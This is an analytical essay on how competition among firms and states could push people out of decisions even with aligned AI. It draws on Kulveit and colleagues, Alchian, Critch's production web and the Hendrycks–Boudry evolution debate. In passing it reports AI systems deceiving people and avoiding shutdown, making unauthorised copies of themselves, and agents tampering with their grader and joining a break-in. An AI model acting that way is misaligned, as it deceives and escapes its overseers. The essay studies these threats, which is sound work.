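# Competitive selection as an explanation of how people could lose control to AI, whatever its design and whoever owns it

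## The claim and the terms it needs

Competitive selection is one explanation of how people might lose control over the economy and the state to artificial intelligence (AI). Firms compete for customers and capital, and states compete for security and influence. If AI systems come to make decisions better or more cheaply than people do, a firm or government that hands its decisions to them gains an advantage over one that keeps people in charge, which then has to do the same or fall behind. This can happen even if nobody wants it and the AI systems do exactly what their owners tell them to do, whoever those owners are.

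Most research on catastrophic risk from AI has dealt with people deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance to make a biological weapon, or with an AI system that has aims its makers never intended and turns on them, perhaps after a period of deception. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route to catastrophe that requires neither. The paper is the main source for the argument examined here, which is narrower than the paper's own.

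### A lender and its loan officers

A hypothetical bank that lends to small businesses buys an AI system to assess applications. At first, a loan officer reads every file before the money goes out. The system proves right more often than the officers, so after a year they read one file in twenty. Eventually they stop, because nobody has found a serious error in months and reading files costs money, though the bank's board has never voted to take people out of lending.

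*Delegation* means letting an AI system make or carry out a decision that a person used to make. The bank delegated a little in the first year and nearly everything by the end.

*Human oversight* is a person's real ability to check, correct or stop what an AI system decides. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) similarly defines it as the capacity to monitor, interpret and intervene. Oversight can remain a formal requirement after that ability is gone, for example when a loan officer signs whatever appears on the screen. European data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority, repeats the official guidance that a decision still falls into this category if an employee routinely applies the machine's output with no actual influence on the result.

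The bank also cannot easily go back. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI wears down the skills that oversight requires. It is a position paper that draws on earlier work on automation, but the mechanism is plausible enough for the bank. An officer who has not read a file in two years will read the next one badly, so the bank has even less reason to ask her.

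*Aligned AI* is AI that reliably does what the person or organization it works for wants. It need not benefit anyone else. For example, an aligned system at a predatory lender helps the lender make predatory loans. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly, for the degree to which any system, including a market or government, gives people what they want. Here the word applies only to AI.

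*Disempowerment* means that people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. It matters which people are meant, since the loan officers have lost their say over loans while the board has kept its own. Kulveit and colleagues mean humanity as a whole, and they distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or even grow richer, but they steer a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, for example because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy.

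The economist Tyler Cowen has asked when humans were ever in control, which is a fair question, since no person or committee runs the world economy. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, quotes the question in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He replies that human preferences, though weighted very unequally, have still shaped most outcomes, because institutions that failed people badly enough broke down or were replaced. On that reading, disempowerment requires only that human preferences used to influence outcomes and then stop doing so, even if nobody was ever in charge.

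### Three ways to explain the same loss

Suppose that twenty years later, none of the bank's staff, its customers or the public can change how small businesses get credit. There are at least three explanations for what went wrong.

According to the *design explanation*, people lost control because the AI pursued an aim that its makers and users did not want. The bank wanted sound loans and trained its system to keep recorded defaults low. The system learned to do this by repeatedly extending bad loans, and by the time anyone noticed, too much of the bank's business depended on it for the bank to remove it.

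On the *ownership explanation*, the AI system works perfectly but serves too few people. For example, a handful of investors own the system that every bank uses, and they set the terms of credit to suit themselves. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a large-scale version in which AI with human-level general ability concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome with very large consequences.

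The *selection explanation* doesn't require a fault in the system's design or in who owns it. The bank's AI system lends exactly as the board asks, and the bank belongs to millions of pension savers. But a rival has dismissed its loan officers and now answers applicants in a minute at a lower rate, so the good borrowers go there. The bank can dismiss its own officers or lose business. Either way, people review fewer loans.

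The three explanations differ on what would bring the loan officers back. If the design explanation is right, a better-built system would restore the board's control and let it decide where people belong. If the ownership explanation is right, new owners could choose to bring the officers back. If selection is at work, the lender would still face the same rival with the same prices after repairing the system and changing shareholders, so the officers would stay out until the rival had to employ loan officers too.

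Real cases can mix all three. A bank hurrying to match a rival may install a system it has not tested, and the winner of the race may end up owning most of the market. Anyone defending the selection explanation therefore has to show that people would lose control even if the other two problems were solved, not just that competition makes those problems worse.

### Why institutions have served people

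Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and states serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people deliberately control them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger part, in their view, is that economies and states have needed human labour and judgment to function, and so have had to keep people fed, schooled and reasonably cooperative. The effect of this dependence is easy to overlook because we have never seen what happens without it.

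For the economy, they point out that consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of US output and that pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent for over a century. People earn money by producing things and direct production by spending it. If AI does the work, wages disappear, and so does the spending that directed production, unless someone redistributes income on an unprecedented scale.

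States have depended on their citizens for taxes and soldiers, and for officials and police who could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who traced inclusive government partly to this dependence. Their test case is the "rentier state", which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources and can more easily ignore its citizens than a state that taxes them. A government that got its revenue from taxing AI companies and policed its streets with machines would resemble a rentier state that no longer needed even a loyal army.

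The paper treats culture in the same way and then argues that we cannot rely on one of the three systems to fix a problem in another. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, the problem moves from the market to the government, because those people depend on the state for everything while it no longer depends on them for revenue.

Mowshowitz agrees with the paper's conclusion but thinks the paper is too kind to existing institutions, which often satisfy people's preferences terribly and get by because there is so much surplus to waste. He also doubts that taxation matters as much as the paper claims, and puts more stress on people's power to stop work or revolt. Dictatorships have needed human labour too, so dependence on people seems to have guaranteed only a minimum of freedom and prosperity, below which a regime or an economy runs short of workers and soldiers.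 Anything above that minimum needs other causes, though losing the minimum would still be a great loss.

### The pressure on firms and states

So far this account has described what would follow if AI replaced people. Its reason for expecting the replacement is competition. In their section on firms' incentives, Kulveit and colleagues predict that AI systems will come to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. Companies that keep strict human oversight would then probably be at a significant disadvantage against companies that cede control, and might even become uncompetitive.

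They add three incentives. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay social contributions and obey labour law for human workers, but face few such burdens when they use AI. And once a job looks likely to disappear, firms and workers stop investing in the skills it needs, which helps make the forecast come true. All this is reasoning about the future, and the passage gives no example of a firm that lost its market because it kept people in charge.

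The parallel passage on states says that, under geopolitical competition, countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind countries that give more power to AI. Moving first may bring large advantages in military technology and diplomacy. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the stronger prediction that military leaders will "inevitably conclude" that faster and potentially cheaper AI systems should replace human operators. The word "inevitably" makes that prediction hard to support.

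Kulveit and colleagues give two other motives for states to delegate to AI, cheaper administration and tighter control. AI officials would not take bribes or build their own power base. A state could have both motives without having a rival. A world government with no enemies might still want an obedient police force, just as a monopolist might still want a smaller payroll. The selection explanation is therefore narrower than the paper's account. It covers only the delegation that happens because somebody else is delegating, which would slow or stop if the rivalry did.

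### Forerunners

The idea predates current AI systems. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that unguided evolution among future minds might favor those that lack much of what people value, possibly even consciousness. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described the general pattern in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). When competition is fierce enough, someone gains an edge by sacrificing something everyone values, the others follow, and they all end up level again without it. His "Ascended Economy?" (2016) applies this to business. It imagines a maker of car batteries that replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with algorithms, each time for sound commercial reasons, until an algorithm-run fund owns the company and its batteries go into trucks that serve other automated firms. The AI researcher Andrew Critch later described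 a related scenario, the "production web".

Alexander did not quite believe his own scenario. He reasoned that people finance the first companies, so they should remain the shareholders at the end of every chain of ownership. Only an accident, or a small drift at each of a hundred layers of companies, would cut them out. He also expected superintelligence to arrive too abruptly for such an economy to form around it.

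### The argument in five premises

The selection explanation can now take a form that lets each part be true or false separately.

1. Firms and states compete for survival or position.
2. Beyond some level of AI capability, keeping people in decisions costs a firm or state ground.
3. Those that pay this cost shrink, give way or copy the others.
4. This holds even if the AI is aligned.
5. It holds whoever owns the AI.

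If all five are true, remedies aimed only at the design of AI or only at its ownership fall short.

The second premise depends on AI crossing a threshold, and for many decisions it may not have done so. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, looked at lending in its research on people and automated systems and found human judgment indispensable in ambiguous cases. A bank that dismissed its loan officers under those conditions would lose money on those cases. But that can change. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), which deals with company law, predicts that boards of directors will stay essential only while people remain at least competitive at some tasks, including monitoring. Even effective oversight has a cost, since supervising systems that carry out tasks on their own can be expensive and can undermine the main reason for buying them (*Regulating AI Agents*,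 2026).

The third premise is that selection pressure turns a disadvantage into a trend. *Selection pressure* is the tendency of competition to make some practices more common because those who follow them grow, survive or are copied, whatever anyone intends. Its strength depends on *slack*, the room a firm or state has to give up an advantage without being ruined or overtaken. A bank with loyal depositors and wide margins can keep its loan officers for decades out of habit or principle, but a bank that barely covers its expenses each quarter cannot. In an industry with enough slack, the third premise could therefore fail for a very long time even if the first two hold.

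The fourth premise closely follows the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that institutions can drift away from human interests even while each AI system successfully follows its local goals. Mowshowitz writes that this can happen without the systems being misaligned, misunderstanding an instruction, revolting or colluding with one another. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and the concentration of power, is among those who doubt that the competitive pressure would persist if AI were aligned.

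Mowshowitz also supplies most of the fifth premise, which he thinks the paper should have added to its six claims as a seventh. He imagines that every person, company and government has a highly capable AI system that obeys its user alone. Owners who insist on approving every step lose to those who let their systems act without waiting for approval, so people still own their systems but no longer direct them. He treats this as close to obvious. Alexander's point about shareholders is the difficulty for this argument, since an owner who gives up daily decisions may still collect the profits and choose how to spend them.

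The conclusion depends on the word "only". Aligned AI would still prevent the disasters that faulty AI causes, and wide ownership would still spread the gains. But neither gives a bank reason to expect a rival to keep its loan officers. The argument's answer is *coordination*, an arrangement in which rivals all hold back, so that none loses ground by doing so. For example, the 2026 paper on military AI suggests that each nation might insist that its adversaries keep human control of their weapons.

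## How competition produces outcomes nobody chose

The first premise is that firms and states compete, and the third is that those that lose ground shrink, give way or copy the others. Neither requires anyone to want people out of decisions. The economist Armen Alchian explained in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) how a market can arrive at a result that none of its members aimed at.

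### Selection without intention

Economists usually assume that firms maximize their profits. Alchian objected that a firm cannot follow this rule when it doesn't know the future, because each choice could turn out in many ways. If one investment has a higher average return and another carries less risk of ruin, neither is "the maximum". He proposed looking at results instead. A firm that makes a profit stays in business and a firm that keeps losing money disappears, whatever their managers were thinking.

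He illustrates this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be. If someone moves the petrol stations to another road, the traffic will appear there instead, even though no traveller has changed course.

In another of his examples, wages rise, and every businessman truthfully tells a survey that he does not adjust his workforce to wages. But the firms that already happened to employ fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine. In the same way, if AI makes loan officers expensive by comparison, the typical lender may come to have people review fewer loans, even if no lender changes its policy.

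In Alchian's account, a firm's survival depends on how it performs relative to its actual competitors. In a race, the fastest runner wins even if all the runners are loafing. A bank that reviews every loan is not at a disadvantage as long as its rivals do the same, which is why coordination could work. The market also selects only for profit. If loan officers catch errors that would have hurt borrowers but cost the bank nothing, catching them does not help the bank survive.

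Alchian gives luck a large role in which firms survive. He borrows a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is level with the other again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's long life is therefore weak evidence that its methods are good, unless we know how many similar firms started out. The same caution applies to a heavily automated lender that does well for a decade.

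### What a firm or a state passes on

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. The members of a population must vary, they must pass their differences on, and the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce. None of these requires genes, so the conditions can apply to firms and states if each condition has a counterpart there.

Competitors often differ in how much human review they require. One lender reviews every loan, another reviews one in twenty, and a third reviews none. One army might require an officer to approve every target, while a neighbouring army lets a machine choose.

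Inheritance is harder to explain because firms do not reproduce as organisms do. Alchian explained it by imitation. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, follows a tradition in economics that compares a firm's routines to genes. Routines are the settled ways of working that store what an organization knows, and they pass from one generation of staff to the next and from one organization to another. A bank's lending manual outlasts its writers, and a bank that opens fifty new branches takes the manual to each. A state's routines persist in its laws, training and equipment.

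The economist Sidney Winter criticized Alchian for neglecting how firms keep and copy successful practices. A bank that made money by accident has no practice that it can repeat or its rivals can copy. AI may weaken this objection, because a bank that could never reproduce the judgment of a rival's good loan officer can buy the lending system that rival uses.

The third condition is differential success. A firm succeeds by gaining customers and capital, or at least by staying solvent, and a state by gaining wealth, territory, allies or influence. The analogy is weaker for states because there are only about two hundred of them, they differ in many other ways, and they seldom disappear, even after decades of bad government. If rivalry drives governments to delegate decisions to AI, it probably does so more by making them afraid of falling behind than by eliminating those that refuse.

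### Three routes to the same result

Competition could put the bank's loan officers out of work in three ways. The bank could keep them and lose customers until it shrinks or fails. It could notice that an automated rival is doing well and copy it. Or it could dismiss them before any customers leave, because the board expects to lose customers if it waits.

Only shrinkage and failure are selection in the strict sense. When a bank copies a rival or acts in anticipation, the same bank survives and its managers change what it does. The distinction can be made exact with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary theory that Harré applies to organizations. For banks that start at the same size, let z be the share of loans that a bank reviews, w the factor by which it grows over a year, and Δz the change in its own practice. A bar marks an average. Then

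w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

The covariance term measures selection: whether banks that review more loans grow faster or slower than the others. The last term is the average change banks make in their own practice, weighted toward the banks that grow more.

Suppose there are two banks of equal size. People review every loan at one and none at the other, so they review half the loans in the market. Over a year, the bank without human review grows by 10 per cent and its rival does not grow. People now review 47.6 per cent of the loans. But if the rival's managers become alarmed during that year and cut human review to 80 per cent of its loans, the share reviewed across the market falls to 38.1 per cent. Selection accounts for 2.4 percentage points of that fall, and the rival's change of policy accounts for 9.5.

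The three routes depend on different conditions. Reviewing loans can cause a bank to fail only if the review costs more than it brings in. Copying requires managers to see that a rival has succeeded and judge why, and they may be wrong. Alchian expected firms to copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, partly because a manager who departs from convention and fails gets the blame. Lenders might therefore dismiss their loan officers because a successful rival did, even if the rival succeeded because it could borrow more cheaply.

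Anticipation requires only a belief, so if every board expects automated lending to win, every bank may automate even though human review was losing them no money. In principle the market could correct this mistake, since a bank that kept good loan officers would make fewer bad loans and grow. But if no bank has kept its officers, the market has no variation to select from. Someone would first have to rebuild a lending department as an experiment, when few people know how to review a loan.

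### How long growth alone would take

A small calculation shows how much depends on copying and anticipation. Suppose that firms without human review start with 5 per cent of a market and firms with it have the other 95 per cent. The ratio between the two shares, or the odds, is 1 to 19. If the firms without review grow faster by a fraction s each quarter, the odds multiply by (1 + s) each quarter. By the time these firms hold 95 per cent of the market the odds are 19 to 1, which is 361 times the starting figure. The number of quarters n therefore has to satisfy

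(1 + s)ⁿ = 361, or n = ln 361 / ln(1 + s)

| Growth advantage per quarter | Time from 5% to half the market | Time from 5% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 quarters (37 years) | 297 quarters (74 years) |
| 5% | 60 quarters (15 years) | 121 quarters (30 years) |
| 10% | 31 quarters (8 years) | 62 quarters (15½ years) |

An advantage of 10 per cent a quarter compounds to 46 per cent a year, a very large lead to hold for fifteen years. At 2 per cent a quarter, a loan officer could start work when the change began and retire before the automated lenders had taken half the market.

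The calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant and that no firm suddenly collapses. But the advantage would grow if AI kept improving, and shrink if the old banks' last customers were the ones who valued talking to a person. A bank without slack might also go bankrupt after two bad years and lose all its customers at once.

Human review disappears faster when firms copy each other than when firms without it simply outgrow the rest. Suppose that all firms are the same size and grow at the same rate, but every quarter a tenth of those that still have people review loans stop doing so. The share of the market with human review then falls from 95 to 5 per cent in seven years. If firms acted in anticipation of the competition, the same fall could happen in a single round of annual budgets.

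A prediction that competition will push people out of most decisions within a decade is therefore mainly a prediction about what managers and ministers will believe about their rivals. Firms that cut human review and give a rival's automation as the reason would be evidence for it. Many bankruptcies among firms that kept people in charge would be stronger evidence, but they would take much of the decade to accumulate.

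### Processes that survive a change of cast

If one bank refuses to automate, another can take its customers. Critch coined the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for this kind of process in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Robust" means that the process continues when someone disrupts part of it, and "agent-agnostic" means that it makes little difference who carries out which step.

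Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The people at the front choose the way, but who is at the front may change during the walk. Someone who wanted to keep one member away from the restaurant might find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else. Critch suspects that repairing or shutting down a particular AI system or company may likewise be harder, and achieve less, than changing the conditions under which all of them operate.

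He makes the case with three versions of a story about the "production web". In the first version, software companies sell a tool that helps managers make profitable decisions, and the tool turns out to be able to do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it heavily fall behind. The most automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other, because they close deals faster that way. Within a few years they replace nearly all their workers, who receive very generous retirement packages. Courts look for harm to consumers but can't find any, because the companies sell people a great many cheap goods.

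The second version begins with a tool that writes software. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and the engineering tools then produce the management tools. In the third version, banks and governments resist more. Some banks automate themselves to keep up with their customers, and regulators demand regular reports on what the companies are doing and how it benefits society. But a few countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to loosen their rules too or fall behind.

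In all three versions, the companies' boards become unable to tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them, and the companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live. Critch argues that the order of events does not matter because competitive pressure acts as a control loop, a mechanism that brings a process back on course after a disturbance. Wherever people still do something slowly, a company can gain by automating it. If managers keep their jobs longer in one version, automating management becomes the next way to save time.

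Critch wrote all three endings himself, so their agreement is not evidence that real economies would converge. He could have written a fourth version in which regulators from several countries agreed on a common rule. The AI in the stories is also faulty, because the companies' real objectives are held in large, opaque networks trained for productivity, and those objectives turn out to conflict with human survival. Without that fault, Critch would need another explanation for the ending, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano pressed this weakness in his reply. The production web therefore supports the premise that competitors follow one another in removing people better than it supports the premise that doing so would be disastrous with aligned AI.

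Critch recommends both making sure that the participants, human or artificial, strongly prefer not to push people aside, and reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He admits that nobody has worked out what level would be tolerable in any given industry. He also cites policy research which found that companies have sometimes competed to raise safety standards, so the effect of competition varies.

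The political scientist Allan Dafoe had earlier made a more general version of this argument in "On Technological Determinism" (2015). He argued that technology can shape society in ways nobody chose over the long run, even though people have real choices about particular inventions. Scholars of technology tend to dismiss the first idea because, whenever they study an invention closely, they find people who could have chosen differently. A minister deciding whether to buy a new weapon does have a real choice, but over many decades and many countries, economic and military competition limits which choices last. A country that turns down a source of wealth or power may fall under the influence of one that accepted it, or may change its mind after seeing the results. Dafoe called this "military-economic adaptationism".

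Competitive selection explains how a large-scale outcome can be predictable even though everyone involved is free to act otherwise. For example, an economist could forecast how many loan officers a country will have in thirty years, even though each bank's board can vote to keep its own. This doesn't establish how tightly competition limits such choices, and it would have to limit them very tightly for the loss of human control to be inevitable.

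### Whether the AI systems themselves evolve

Alchian and Dafoe describe competition among organizations or societies, while some recent writers apply the theory of evolution to AI systems themselves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) imagines companies adapting AI systems to many different tasks and giving them different limits. A careful company tells its system not to break the law, while a less careful one tells its system not to get caught breaking it. The second system can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things the first can't, so it does better and other companies copy it. Over many generations, some of which might last only minutes, the systems that spread would be those that deceive people, acquire power and avoid being switched off. Hendrycks calls such systems selfish, meaning that they pursue their own interests with little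 regard for people.

Hendrycks also expects companies to drop human checks after a long run without corrections, as the bank did, and he expects companies and countries that resist to lose out. This selection explanation would hold even if every AI system remained perfectly obedient. It is therefore separate from the claim about selfish AI, which has drawn much of the controversy over the paper.

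The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They accept that AI development may meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but note that dog breeding does too. In their view, the outcome depends on who decides which individuals reproduce. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* applies the same test to house cats, which it counts as only partly domesticated because most of them roam and choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that people choose which AI systems to keep and copy, and want docile and helpful ones, so even a ruthless market need not produce selfish AI. They agree with Hendrycks that advanced AI would be a grave danger if it "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

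The comparison with breeding fits current AI development quite well. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the most prominent selection pressure on today's most powerful systems is training, in which an algorithm adjusts the system step by step towards an objective. The developers choose the objective. Heylighen (2026) writes in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that living things have goals of their own because they must keep themselves alive, whereas a language model produces output for other people and takes its goals from their requests.

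In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made a similar distinction but were much more worried about where AI falls. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment without anyone imposing it. One of their examples is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites emerged, followed by parasites of those parasites. The three researchers think AI research is gradually moving closer to an ecosystem scenario. They want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under central human control, which must be "absolute and complete", in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

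The two camps interpret some of the same cases differently. Müller and his co-authors see the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly rewrites software agents and keeps promising versions, as a step towards open-ended evolution. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that the agents reproduce only if they do well on programming tests that people selected. Müller and his co-authors also argue that farmers kept control of animals they bred for traits like milk or fur, while developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which is what has let people control animals. Boudry answers that people have bred chess computers for ability for decades without losing control of them. But a chess computer only plays chess, so it is weak evidence about a system that can access a company's bank accounts and hire staff.

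They also disagree about the effect of having so many breeders. Anyone can copy and modify an AI system whose developers have published it, so hobbyists, customers and criminals all influence which versions spread. Müller and his co-authors think this resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry points out that thousands of people bred dogs, each with their own ideas, and produced a great variety rather than a single vicious type. If a criminal breeds an AI system for fraud, the harm comes from the criminal's intentions, not from blind evolution.

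Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary for PNAS. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in July with three main points in *Reply to Boudry*.

- Breeders can judge a complex system only by how it behaves, and tests of behaviour may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. The more useful a system becomes, the harder it may be to control.
- AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. The authors concede that evolution did not produce these abilities, but uncontrolled evolution would need them.
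- When the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, governments should act on the worst of them without waiting for certainty.

The last point is about how to act under uncertainty, and it doesn't settle whether selection currently favours selfish AI. The point about testing is stronger. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes an evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The episode doesn't show that the agents had evolved to behave this way. But breeders have to be able to tell good animals from bad ones, and these agents were interfering with the test that developers would use to do the same with AI.

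Researchers could settle parts of the dispute by measurement. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone specifies how to tell when a system is evolvable enough to need controls. Experiments can also show which traits a market rewards, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) attempts this on a small scale.

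### Breeders who have competitors

Even if Boudry and Friederich are right that people decide which AI systems spread and breed them to be useful and obedient, the bank in the earlier example still has a rival that approves loans in a minute. Successful breeding increases the pressure on the bank. It would hesitate to replace its loan officers with a system that might deceive it, but it has a strong reason to replace them with a dependable one. AI can therefore be dangerous without being selfish, a point another contribution to the debate makes in its title, "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous".

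The comparison with breeding also leaves out competition between the breeders. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that people will at first control which AI systems multiply by deciding which ones receive computing resources, even if the systems design their own successors. These people will often work for a company that has to pay for the computers. They can give the resources to a system that always waits for human approval, but if a faster system brings in more money, they will have less to hand out next year than competitors who chose the faster one.

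Medieval dog breeders mostly had more freedom than that. A breeder who liked small, fluffy dogs could keep breeding them while his neighbour bred hounds, and neither drove the other out of business. The variety that reassures Boudry depends on breeders being free to follow their own tastes. Some lenders will have this freedom, such as a private bank whose customers pay extra to deal with a person, but a lender whose customers compare interest rates on a website has much less.

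Boudry comes close to saying this himself. He accepts that companies may select AI systems for their power to keep people hooked, and he compares this to the harm done by tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. He argues that such harm comes from human intentions like profit-making rather than from blind evolution. That is a good answer to someone who fears selfish machines, but it doesn't help the bank, which has to make a profit to stay in business.

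*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* extends the argument to people's efforts to steer AI, which are also under selection. If everyone benefits equally from well-behaved AI, then steering it is a public good, and natural selection favours people who leave the work to others. For example, if one bank paid for thorough tests of a lending system that the whole industry uses, every bank would benefit from the corrections, but only the bank that paid would have to charge its borrowers more to cover them.

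The objection does weaken the selection explanation in one respect. According to Boudry and Friederich, evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents with foresight direct it, and boards and cabinets consist of such agents. Firms would shrink and fail even if nobody understood why, much as Alchian's travellers run out of petrol. But copying and anticipation depend on people who have some idea of what they are doing, and the calculation of market shares showed that any rapid loss of human control would have to happen mostly in these two ways. The fast version of the selection explanation is therefore the least like natural selection, and biology gives it little support. A board that can foresee losing customers to an automated rival can also foresee that no bank will have an advantage once they have all automated, so it may ask the government for a rule that applies to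 every bank.

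## When human oversight costs a firm ground

The second premise is that beyond some level of AI capability, a firm that keeps people in its decisions loses ground to firms that don't. This premise holds for a particular firm only if human review costs that firm more than it brings in.

### The price of a second look

A bank has to pay its loan officers' wages. Their reviews also take time, during which an applicant may go elsewhere, and limit how much the bank can lend, since a department that reads 200 files a day cannot handle 2,000 applications a day. But loan officers catch some bad loans. They may also win over customers who want a person to look at their case, reduce the number of lawsuits, and satisfy any law that requires a human decision.

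Leaving aside delay and trust for now, reviewing a decision pays if

(p₀ − p₁) × s × L > c

Here p₀ is the probability of an error without review, p₁ is the probability after review, L is the total loss an error causes, s is the share of that loss the firm bears, and c is the cost of one review.

Suppose a bank pays $20 to have a person review each loan decision an AI system makes, and review cuts the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. On a thousand loans, the bank spends $20,000 and avoids eight errors, so review pays if an error costs the bank more than $2,500. Then the bank buys a better system that errs in only 0.1 per cent of cases, and review cuts that to 0.05 per cent. The same $20,000 now avoids half an error on average, so review pays only if an error costs more than $40,000.

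| AI system | Errors without review | Errors with review | Loss above which review pays, if the bank bears all of it | The same, if the bank bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1% | 0.2% | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Better | 0.1% | 0.05% | $40,000 | $400,000 |

Better AI therefore weakens the bank's reason to pay for review. In this example the officers also became less effective, catching four in five errors at first and only half later. But even if they had kept catching four in five, the threshold would have risen to $25,000, because there were so few errors left to catch.

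A firm has even less reason to keep human review when the losses fall on other people. Suppose that with the better system, a wrong decision does $100,000 of damage, most of it to a borrower who loses her business. Reviewing a loan then prevents $50 of damage on average and costs $20, so it is worth doing. But if the bank bears only a tenth of the damage, each review saves it only $5, so the bank has a good commercial reason to stop.

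Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a model of the whole economy around a similar comparison in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Automating a task keeps getting cheaper as the cost of computing falls, but checking the result takes human time, which doesn't get cheaper. Some tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. The economists call this the "runaway risk zone", where each firm gains by using AI unchecked and society bears much of the risk. They add that if experts' wages rise, checking becomes more expensive where it matters most. The model shows that these incentives are coherent, but it doesn't measure how many real tasks fall in the zone.

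Delay adds to the cost of review when rivals answer faster. If review takes a day, one applicant in fifty therefore leaves for a faster bank, and a loan earns $500, then the delay costs $10 per application. This brings the total cost of review to $30 and raises the thresholds in the first column of losses to $3,750 and $60,000. The $10 would disappear if every bank took a day.

A bank could sensibly keep some human review long after it no longer pays to have loan officers read every file. A bank that trusts its system with small loans may go on to use it for office buildings, so L could grow as fast as the error rate falls. The bank can also apply the rule loan by loan and keep its officers for the largest ones. And unlike a tired officer's mistakes, an AI system's errors tend to repeat, so a faulty system may misjudge every bakery in the country. An officer who reads one file in twenty costs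 only $1 per loan and might still notice the pattern.

Experiments suggest that people make a rough version of this calculation. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), participants in one set of studies checked AI output more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. Official advice is similar. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action when an AI system performs long chains of them, and suggests relaxing approval requirements as the system proves reliable. A careful bank that followed this advice would also review fewer loans as its system improved, even if it had no rival.

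### Whether the reviewer improves the decision

The rule assumes that review reduces errors, but it can also add them. In an experiment on lie detection, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) compared people who saw a model's verdicts with the model alone. The people were right 76 per cent of the time and the model 90 per cent. Human review raised the error rate from 10 to 24 per cent, so it would not have been justified however large the loss from an error. Another group, who saw verdicts from a weak model, did only slightly better than chance and not significantly better than the model.

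People are bad at spotting lies, so loan officers may do better in their own field. But the pattern extends beyond lie detection. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together did help when the AI was not the better of the two. Human review therefore seems most useful before AI overtakes the reviewer, which is also when firms have the least reason to remove it.

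The way people review an AI's answers also affects accuracy. Usually a person sees the AI's answer first and then accepts or rejects it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested having the person and the AI judge the case independently before a person approves the final choice. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from medical diagnosis to the likelihood of rearrest, the independent method was more accurate. It also did better when the AI explained its advice, except where people were no more accurate than a coin toss. For a bank, the independent method takes longer, because an officer has to assess the whole file before she sees the AI's answer.

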